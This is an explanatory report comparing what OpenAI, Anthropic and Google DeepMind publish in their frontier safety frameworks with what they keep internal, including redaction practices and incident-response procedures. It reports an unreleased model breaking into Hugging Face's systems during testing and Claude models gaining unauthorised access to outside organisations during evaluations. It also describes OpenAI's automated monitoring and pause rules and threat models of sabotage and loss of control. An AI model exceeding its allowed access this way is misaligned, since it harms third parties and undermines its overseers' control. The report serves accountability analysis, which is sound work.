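# Public and internal safety frameworks at frontier AI companies: accountability, confidentiality and trade secrets

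## What frontier safety frameworks are and who sees which version

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its most capable models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, and what it will do if it finds that ability. Frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) publish these frameworks, but the published version is not always the fullest one. For example, OpenAI released a twenty-page *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, which it offers as the "publicly available summary" of its Safety & Security Framework under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The public knows the fuller document exists because OpenAI mentions it, but can judge its content only from the summary.

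OpenAI also uses the same twenty-page document to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, but there it presents the document as the framework itself, not a summary of one. It also has an older voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older policy remains the foundation of its approach, "including our internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI therefore has two public documents, at least one fuller document that is not public, and some internal practices that neither law requires.

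A company's public framework is the safety framework it publishes. Its internal policy consists of the unpublished rules, procedures and reports that staff use to apply the public framework or go beyond it. A company has a two-tier arrangement when its internal policy is more detailed than its public framework.

### The parts of a framework

A framework starts from a threat, meaning a way a model could contribute to severe harm. For example, when OpenAI assessed the model Astra in August and September 2026, the threat was that someone would use it to break into well-defended computer systems.

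For each threat, the company sets a threshold, a level of capability or risk that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). According to its extracts, a High model needs the safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development.

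Staff then run evaluations to learn whether the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI says it sets in advance the levels of performance that may indicate a model has reached it. Some tests can help rule this out, but no test result can confirm it alone, so the company also consults experts, has people attack the model to find its weaknesses, and looks at outside evaluations. The final finding is "a holistic judgment". Astra's preliminary results were strong enough that in August OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. On September 1, after more testing, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

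A safeguard is any measure that reduces the risk. For Astra, Help Net Security lists isolated testing environments, restricted access to networks and tools, extra monitoring, and stronger protection of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned, which a thief could steal). OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

Someone must make the final decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on this. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) assigns this decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, though the board must also approve in some cases.

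A member of the public can follow this whole sequence for Astra but, unlike the staff, doesn't have the figures for the performance levels fixed in advance. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions these levels without giving the figures.

Not every framework has all of these parts. All twelve in METR's comparison describe safeguards for release and some form of accountability. All except Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's set capability thresholds. Eight state conditions under which the company would halt development of a model, arguably the most expensive commitment to keep.

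### From voluntary policy to legal duty

METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one on September 19 of that year. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and the protections each would require, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind later published its Frontier Safety Framework.

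In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies before that, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). The others agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, but not all of them did. Four more companies joined later, but METR counted only twelve published frameworks in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier, undated index, lists Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories without a framework, and none of the three is among the twelve. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

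Governments then turned part of this practice into law. GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act), New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A company may respond to such a law with a compliance framework, a public framework written to meet legal requirements, and keep its voluntary policy separate. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a compliance framework, and Anthropic also addresses SB 53's requirements outside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

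The voluntary policies keep changing in the meantime. Anthropic's is in its ninth version. Since February 2026 it has separated what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Anyone comparing a company's conduct with a stated commitment (a published sentence about what the company will do) therefore has to use the version in force at the time.

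### The transparency clause of the Seoul commitments

The Seoul text is short and voluntary, and it contains an early statement of the two-tier arrangement. An unofficial copy is available as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in a database of AI policy documents. Its first five paragraphs deal with assessing risks, setting thresholds and reducing risks, and the sixth with accountability inside the company. Paragraph VII then commits the signatories to "public transparency on the implementation" of those six paragraphs, with an exception for two kinds of information:

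- information whose publication would increase risk;
- "sensitive commercial information", where publication would divulge it "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit".

The exception begins "except insofar as", so it covers only the material whose disclosure would do the damage. A company that cannot publish one test protocol still owes the public an account of the rest. Commercial sensitivity alone is not enough to justify withholding information, because it must be weighed against the benefit to society of disclosure. (It is unclear from the grammar whether the same weighing applies to information that would increase risk.) The text does not specify who does the weighing, so in practice it is left to the company that wants to withhold the information.

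The signatories did not define "sensitive commercial information". The phrase is looser than "trade secret", which means information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An embarrassing internal estimate of how well a safeguard works might well be commercially sensitive, but it is less clear whether it would also be a trade secret. Paragraph VII does not require anyone to determine whether it is.

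The second sentence of the clause sets up a two-tier arrangement. Where companies cannot publish the details, they "should still share" them with trusted actors "as appropriate". Trusted actors include a company's home government or a body that government appoints. On this reading, a good reason to withhold information from the public does not by itself justify withholding it from trusted actors.

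The sentence is weaker than the main commitments because it uses "should" where they use "will", and "as appropriate" lets a company decide that little sharing is called for. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. For OpenAI and Anthropic that is the United States, so the clause gives a European or British regulator no express claim to see anything from them, though the list of trusted actors is open-ended. Under paragraph VIII, companies are to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its framework, so a company could comply by explaining that outsiders take no part.

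Anthropic's current policy allows it to remove material from a public report on the two grounds for exception in the Seoul text, public safety and proprietary information, and adds legal obligations and personal privacy. The policy states that this list is not exhaustive. Anthropic also commits to saying when it has removed something and aims to give a brief reason, which goes further than paragraph VII.

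### Who receives what

"Public" and "internal" are two ends of a scale. Several groups of readers fall between the general public and the few people who draft a risk assessment. A company may prepare a different version of a document for each group by redacting it, which means removing material before that group receives it. A system card, in the table below, is a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards that a company publishes with the model. A Risk Report is Anthropic's periodic assessment of the risks of its models.

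| Reader | What typically reaches them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The framework, system cards, and redacted risk assessments | Anthropic commits to a public Risk Report every three to six months |
| Staff | Fuller versions, depending on clearance | At least 200 Anthropic employees are to receive the unredacted Risk Report, and all regular-clearance staff a minimally redacted one |
| The board | Major risk assessments and changes to the framework | OpenAI presents material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish company |
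| The regulator | Whatever a law or code calls for, including reports of serious incidents | OpenAI says that it reports qualifying incidents to the authorities within the legal deadlines |
| The external reviewer | Unpublished safety material, under a duty of confidence | Anthropic says that it will redact a reviewer's copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights |

The table records what the two companies say they do, which is weaker evidence than confirmation that a report was handed over. Their commitments also differ in strength. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts. Anthropic requires outside review only when a Risk Report both covers models above a high threshold for automating AI research and has a public version that lacks information a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. Anthropic's own officers, its board or its Long-Term Benefit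 Trust (a body that elects part of the board) decide whether the missing information meets that standard. According to Anthropic, the Trust has also been able to request a review in other cases since April 2026.

Two hundred employees who have read the full report can notice if the public version misrepresents it, and Anthropic gives this as a reason for circulating the full report widely among staff. This check depends on those employees being willing to raise concerns and on someone listening to them.

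### Three things that "internal" can mean

When a company refers to its internal safety policy, it may mean a fuller version of a public document. The clearest case is the unredacted Risk Report. Under Anthropic's policy, its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, should exist in at least three versions, for the public, for regular-clearance staff and for those who see everything. OpenAI's Safety & Security Framework seems to be another case, since OpenAI calls the public document its summary, although it is much harder to tell from a summary than from a redacted page where material is missing. Someone who has both the fuller and the public version can compare them and tell the public whether the cuts were reasonable.

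It may instead mean a working procedure beneath the public framework. OpenAI maintains an AI Safety Incident Response Plan and says publicly that it contains the steps for deciding whether an event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. The Frontier Governance Framework does not reproduce the criteria, and there is no public version of the plan. Outsiders can therefore read a description of the process, but not the test that staff apply to decide whether an event is an incident.

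It may also mean a separate policy on a related subject. Anthropic's rules for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy are an example, since they govern how staff raise complaints, not how the company tests a model. Anthropic mentioned these rules in *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, and commenters on LessWrong argued over whether it should publish them. One suggested an easier alternative, in which Anthropic would show the policy to an external auditor, who would then say publicly whether it was any good. This example overlaps with a working procedure, because the current Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the main features of the reporting process, including anonymous reports and a choice of recipients. But a public framework need not mention a separate policy at all, and in that case outsiders would not know to ask for it.

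## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish and what they keep internal

The public frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all refer to material they do not include, but they differ in how much they reveal about it. OpenAI names particular unpublished plans, and Anthropic explains how it turns an internal report into a public one. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the current framework for Google DeepMind's models, mostly mentions that an assessment or approval takes place.

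| Company | Main public documents | What the company mentions there but does not reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, Frontier Governance Framework, system cards | The Safety & Security Framework, the AI Safety Incident Response Plan, a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, Frontier Compliance Framework, redacted Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports | The unredacted Roadmap and Risk Reports, staff feedback on each Risk Report, records of suspected breaches of the policy |
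| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | The alert thresholds for its tests, response plans, safety cases for particular models |

Almost everything outsiders know about the third column comes from the companies themselves.

### OpenAI's two public frameworks

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest that OpenAI has published. Under it, as OpenAI explains, the company's leadership can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI writes that this policy and the Frontier Governance Framework together describe its practices, so a reader needs both. They don't cover quite the same ground:

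- The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that meet certain legal definitions. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on the amounts of computing power that those laws use as a cut-off.
- The Frontier Governance Framework is mainly for models that OpenAI has released. It covers models in internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight. The Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold applies during development too.
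- In the Frontier Governance Framework, severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.
- Instead of High and Critical thresholds, the Frontier Governance Framework has three numbered tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control over a model. Its top cyber tier reads much like the Critical threshold. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring a model after release.

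The voluntary policy covers unreleased models more clearly than the compliance framework does, and this difference mattered in 2026. OpenAI had not released Astra when it first warned about the model's abilities. During a test that summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also gives less detail than its Preparedness Framework about who approves a release, and refers the reader to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for the rest. OpenAI could therefore change who decides by rewriting that appendix, without changing the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI promises a public changelog within 30 days of any material update to the Frontier Governance Framework, but it is unclear whether a change to the appendix would count.

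The Safety & Security Framework is fuller than these two documents, but the public knows it only from its summary. For each model it approves, OpenAI also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. Knowing those conditions would be especially useful to outsiders, who could then notice when one occurred. OpenAI says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards, but it doesn't specify that those details will include these conditions.

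The frameworks also involve further internal reports. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced Safeguards Reports, which the Safety Advisory Group reviews, and said OpenAI would publish its findings with each frontier release. The published findings may be a good deal shorter than the reports. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, called the new version clearly better than the old one. But it found that the sections on safeguards generally omit the level of assurance, meaning how sure OpenAI has to be that a safeguard works, and argued that without this the framework is not much of a commitment. The Safeguards Reports may contain such a standard, but readers cannot tell from the public text.

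### A worked example: incident response

OpenAI's account of how it handles safety incidents takes up two pages of the Frontier Governance Framework. It makes a good example because the place where the public text stops is easy to see. OpenAI tells the reader that:

- it may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press, or its own review of activity on and off its platform;
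- staff then assess the event under the AI Safety Incident Response Plan;
- response teams contain the incident and establish its cause, scope and impact;
- the company works on longer-term fixes, and may hold a retrospective;
- it analyses whether the law or a voluntary commitment requires it to tell anyone outside.

OpenAI also discloses that the plan has a broad scope, uses definitions OpenAI chose for operational use, and covers more than the incidents reportable by law. Staff could therefore handle an incident under the plan that no regulator hears about. A separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan may cover some of the reportable incidents.

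Now suppose that an engineer on a night shift notices something odd. An agent (a model that acts through software tools with little supervision) has sent requests from a training run to a server outside the company. The public text is enough to tell her that somebody has to assess the event under the plan. It is no help with the next ten minutes. To act, she would need at least the items below. **This list is an inference from what the job requires. OpenAI has not published the plan, which may look quite different.**

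- A test for what counts as an incident, ideally with examples. (Does a request count if the firewall blocked it?)
- Severity levels, and the facts that separate one level from the next.
- A deadline for each step, and the moment from which it runs.
- The role of the person who decides, and a substitute for when that person is asleep.
- A rule on whether she can stop the training run herself or needs permission first.
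- Instructions for preserving the logs.
- A way to choose between the AI plan and the cybersecurity plan, since this event could fall under both.
- The person who judges whether the company must report the event, and by when.
- The conditions for restarting the run, and who confirms that they hold.

OpenAI has since published a few rules of roughly this kind. Its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes a new monitoring system that starts with automated detectors, which inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it generates. The detectors pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's actions and reasoning for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity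 surfaces in this system.

If the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the alert has the highest priority and goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This is much closer to something the engineer could use, because it includes a trigger, recipients, a time limit and a default action for when nobody is sure. An outsider can work out that an hour might pass between detection and pause if each step took its full 30 minutes. Several items on the list are still missing, such as who decides if the three teams disagree and who may restart the run. OpenAI doesn't say whether these rules belong to the Incident Response Plan, and it describes the paging procedure as its "current implementation", so staff may already follow a different one.

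The missing definition of an incident also matters in practice. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if all 80 events took place, a reader of the Frontier Governance Framework couldn't tell how many were incidents by OpenAI's own definition, or how severe its staff should have considered them.

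### Whether OpenAI rewrote its rules after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI changed its practices quickly after the breach, but the Preparedness Framework seems to have changed more slowly, if at all. Axios and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) both described the planned change as a rewrite. In its own post of August 18, OpenAI said more mildly that it "will evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations.

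Both outlets also reported that most of the framework dates from 2023. This is slightly inconsistent with the April 2025 revision, which AI Lab Watch treated as a rewrite with a more sensible structure. The outlets may have meant the basic thresholds.

The later record suggests that the new text took months, and it may still be unfinished:

- When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on September 1, it linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.
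- On September 28 it published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to continue. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It is unclear whether this means a new Preparedness Framework or a separate document.
- On November 5 it gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. Its predecessor had been rated High, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The two old thresholds were evidently still in use.
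- On November 18 it described its safeguards stage by stage in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, with sandboxes (isolated environments) during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

By August OpenAI had changed its working rules to require the new monitoring for all evaluations with tools, and for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), on models at least as capable as its Sol model. From August 7 it also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. It required stronger isolation for code written by a model, and set up network controls so that one compromised component would not by itself give a model access to the internet. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until they met the new standard.

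For several months, then, someone who read only the Preparedness Framework would have had an outdated picture of OpenAI's practice. OpenAI's blog posts were more accurate. But its promise of a changelog applies to the Frontier Governance Framework, not to blog posts, so OpenAI can change its description from one post to the next without logging the change.

The Next Web remarked that, until the new framework appears, the only number anyone can hold OpenAI to is the extra computing power its monitoring uses, about 20 percent of the computing it monitors. That is only OpenAI's estimate, and the company says the figure varies widely. The 30-minute limits are probably more useful to an outsider, although OpenAI words the first as an aim and the second as an expectation.

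### Anthropic's policy, Roadmap and Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (in version 3.4 since July 8, 2026), Risk Reports, a Frontier Safety Roadmap that sets out what the company plans to improve, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations.

Anthropic explains the separation partly by a difference in definitions. Its voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, while laws such as SB 53 set specific thresholds. Whether Anthropic treats an event as catastrophic therefore depends on which document applies. An attack that killed sixty people would exceed the threshold in OpenAI's compliance framework but fall far short of the examples in Anthropic's voluntary policy.

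The Responsible Scaling Policy has become less prescriptive since 2023. Earlier editions defined AI Safety Levels with specific lists of controls. In October 2024 Anthropic removed some numerical rules, such as using 1 percent of computing power to draw out a model's full abilities and keeping a sixfold safety buffer. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that staff argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, because, it said, its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In the current version, Anthropic asks for strong arguments that a risk is under control and mostly leaves open which tests or controls would support them.

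In exchange, Anthropic began to write more about what it had done. The 2024 version introduced reports on capabilities and safeguards, and the 2026 version introduced Risk Reports. Some of the detail has therefore moved from rules set before a decision to reports that largely describe decisions staff have already made. Readers may now learn more about a particular model, but they have fewer precise rules to compare with the company's conduct.

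Some of the public text is still very exact, and the best example is the threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example in which, in a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of AI training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, two years of progress fit into one, and the factor is 9 × 9 = 81.

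Even with a precise public definition, an outsider can't do this calculation for Anthropic's models. It requires the company's internal estimate of the normal rate, a comparison with the fastest progress over at least three generations of models, and a judgement about what caused the change. Anthropic already had to revise the threshold in July 2026 because of such a judgement. It specified that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

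Anthropic shares its full Frontier Safety Roadmap with all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and publishes a redacted version. The Roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic says it will grade its progress openly and keep old Roadmaps online so that readers can notice if it lowers a goal. For the automated-research threshold, for example, the company wants to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also wants its internal testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to report such flaws through its bug bounty programme.

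Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report, other staff check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Trust then receive the decision, the report and the staff feedback. Anthropic promises to publish a version of the report, but its policy contains no such promise about the feedback. If several employees thought an assessment was too optimistic, the board would see their objections, but the public might not.

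When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits either to keep following that description or to track and report noteworthy changes. Those changes will usually appear in the next Risk Report, three to six months later. Until then, readers can't be sure that the safeguard is still in place.

Before version 3.4, Anthropic required itself to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff. Version 3.4 reduced this requirement to a group of at least 200. Anthropic explains that some information may be both material to the risk assessment and so sensitive that fewer people should have it, especially as the company grows. This is a frank admission, since it means that an ordinary employee may lack facts that affect the conclusion.

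Records of possible breaches are even more private. Anthropic documents each report from staff that the company may have broken the policy, along with its findings, and updates the board every quarter. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly. It "may" also tell the public, but does not have to.

### What Google DeepMind leaves to internal judgement

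Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, dated April 17, 2026, has two kinds of threshold. A Critical Capability Level is the point at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. A Tracked Capability Level, new in this version, is a lower point at which the harm could be significant but not severe.

Google says its staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a critical level. For each critical level, they also set an alert threshold that a model should reach first. If a model reaches the alert threshold, they assess the risk and form a response plan. If it reaches the critical level, they write a safety case, and "the appropriate governance function" must find the remaining risk acceptable before Google releases the model to the public. Internal uses that Google considers high-risk also need this approval if the model has reached a critical level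 for automated AI research or misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend).

The outline is clear enough, but the decisions that matter most depend on judgements that a reader can't reproduce:

- Google gives no values for the alert thresholds. It may also respond to an alert by updating the threshold, if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That could be quite reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy. An outsider couldn't distinguish it from moving a limit because a model had reached it.
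- Google lists considerations for deciding what risk is acceptable, without a cut-off. One of them is whether models from other companies have similar abilities and weak safeguards, in which case Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk.
- Google recommends a level of security for each critical level, but it can accept a different one that it assesses as adequate, for example because it matches the protection of similar models.
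- Google may skip the full assessment for a release that it considers low-risk, such as one to a few trusted testers.
- Google says that it has clearly defined responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", in a section on governance that consists of one paragraph. It names no committee or officer there. OpenAI and Anthropic at least identify the group or the person who advises or decides.

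Google's thresholds are also harder to apply than OpenAI's. Google defines its critical level for cyberattacks as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's top cyber tier is a list of abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. An independent tester could in principle check whether a model has such an ability. To apply Google's definition, the tester would have to estimate how many more attacks would happen and how much damage they would do. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

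Unlike OpenAI with its Safety & Security Framework, Google doesn't say in its framework that a fuller internal version exists. Some more specific rules very likely do exist, because the framework mentions internal risk taxonomies, safety cases and regular assessments of Google's own adherence, and because staff could hardly run the procedure without knowing where an alert threshold lies and whose approval they need. This evidence gives little indication of how detailed those rules are or whether they are all written down.

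### How strong the evidence for internal policies is

The best evidence about internal documents comes from formal documents in which a company names an internal one and describes its function. Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports must contain more than the redacted versions, and Anthropic has committed to marking where it made cuts. The evidence for OpenAI's Incident Response Plan is nearly as strong, because OpenAI describes the plan in a compliance framework. If that description is accurate, the plan is more specific than the framework, but readers can't tell from the framework whether the plan's procedures are any good.

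Broader company statements are weaker evidence. When OpenAI refers to internal practices beyond what the law requires, it may mean unpublished rules, or mostly practices it already describes in the Preparedness Framework. The evaluation agreements it announced in November 2026 are more informative. ITPro reports that OpenAI said four outside organisations would receive some of the internal resources its researchers use, including technical documentation, monitoring systems and training data, depending on the evaluation. The announcement is still the company's own account, but people outside OpenAI will now be able to contradict it.

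Hearsay is the weakest kind of evidence about what companies keep internal. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, remarked that Google DeepMind's safety team had more detailed plans than the company had published. His remark is consistent with the gaps in Google's framework. But he was writing from outside the company, about two years before the current version of the framework, and a safety team's plan does not necessarily bind the people who release models.

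Staff have also spoken on the record, though mostly about practice rather than documents. The Next Web reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped in the Hugging Face breach, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the August briefing that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI confirmed the general point in writing, saying that its earlier monitoring had focused on the internal deployments and training runs it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

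Internal practice can be looser than the public text, as well as stricter. About two months before the breach, OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." (Egress is outgoing network traffic.) The sentence may have been true, since a default allows exceptions and a sandbox can be weak, but most readers would have assumed that an unreleased model couldn't get from a test into another company's systems. Anthropic has had a similar problem. It said in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during evaluations that staff had misconfigured, so the protection was presumably weaker than they had intended.

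Even simple facts about OpenAI can be hard to establish from outside. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written in May, lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who may propose changes to it. The post therefore existed in May, but the document doesn't show what happened to the team in July.

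## Why companies publish less detail than they work by

A framework can be vague because the company has no precise rule, or because it has one and keeps it internal. Companies have given reasons for both, but most of the public explanation comes from Anthropic. In addition to the company's official statements, Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of its framework, defends the rewrite at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He stresses that the views in it are his own.

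### Tests that go out of date

Anthropic's scientific reason is that test results often don't settle how dangerous a model is. When it announced the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

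The same thing happened in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards (the third of its AI Safety Levels) before determining whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. This confused some readers. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how the company distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

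A precise rule can also make testing worse. Anthropic used to require a full assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this made teams test often instead of testing thoroughly or improving their methods, so the company extended the interval to six months in October 2024. The company also argued that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or be too cautious.

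The usual way to handle an uncertain measurement is to add a safety margin. A company can set its trigger well below the level that worries it and accept that it will sometimes add safeguards too early. Anthropic had such a margin, the sixfold buffer, but dropped it because the science couldn't support a precise figure. A rough margin may still be better than one that staff have to argue about each time.

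Uncertainty also doesn't explain why a company would withhold its current test. OpenAI, for example, could publish the performance levels it sets in advance, with a date and a warning that they may change.

### What a precise promise costs

Under Anthropic's old policy, the company would have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, for weapons or for AI research, and the safeguards weren't ready. Karnofsky thought they couldn't be ready in time, since they seemed to include protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company actually made unreasonable calls. As an employee, he isn't a neutral judge of that, but people rarely volunteer that they felt this kind of pressure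 at their own company.

Karnofsky also thinks the old promises misdirected some work. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, staff put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's network, so that a thief couldn't easily copy the weights. He considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

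A promise is supposed to create pressure, which is a problem for this argument. If staff might shade a finding because of its consequences for the company, the company can reduce those consequences or let somebody else make the finding. For the industry, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. In its own policy, it has mostly reduced the consequences instead, and Karnofsky expects this to make honest Risk Reports easier to write.

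Anthropic lists protecting trade secrets among its grounds for redacting a Risk Report. Neither its announcement nor Karnofsky's post gives fear of legal action as a reason for publishing less detail. Outsiders may still infer that motive, and it is plausible, because a precise sentence is easier to enforce than a vague one when a law obliges a company to follow its own framework.

### Competitors and the end of the pause pledge

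Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause if its safeguards weren't ready had what GovAI describes as a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

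Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the pledge. The company justified this as a collective action problem, meaning a situation in which each party acting alone can't get the result that all of them could get together:

- The risk of catastrophe depends on every frontier developer, not just one.
- If one of them pauses and the rest continue with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace.
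- The company that paused also falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.
- A pause by one company could therefore leave the world less safe.

Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", and the sentence remains in the July 2026 version. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said more bluntly that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". According to Slashdot, the chief executive and the board approved the new policy unanimously.

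For each threshold, the policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for everyone. In version 3.4 the two columns look roughly like this:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
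| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend such safeguards to more uses, and tell policymakers about the most worrying routes to a weapon | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level SL4 |
| A model has enough access and independence that it could plausibly sabotage important work | Describe its abilities, its tendencies and the monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the model will not carry out such sabotage |
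| A model can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, assess the model's behaviour and publish the findings | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders (including the chief executive) and the model itself |

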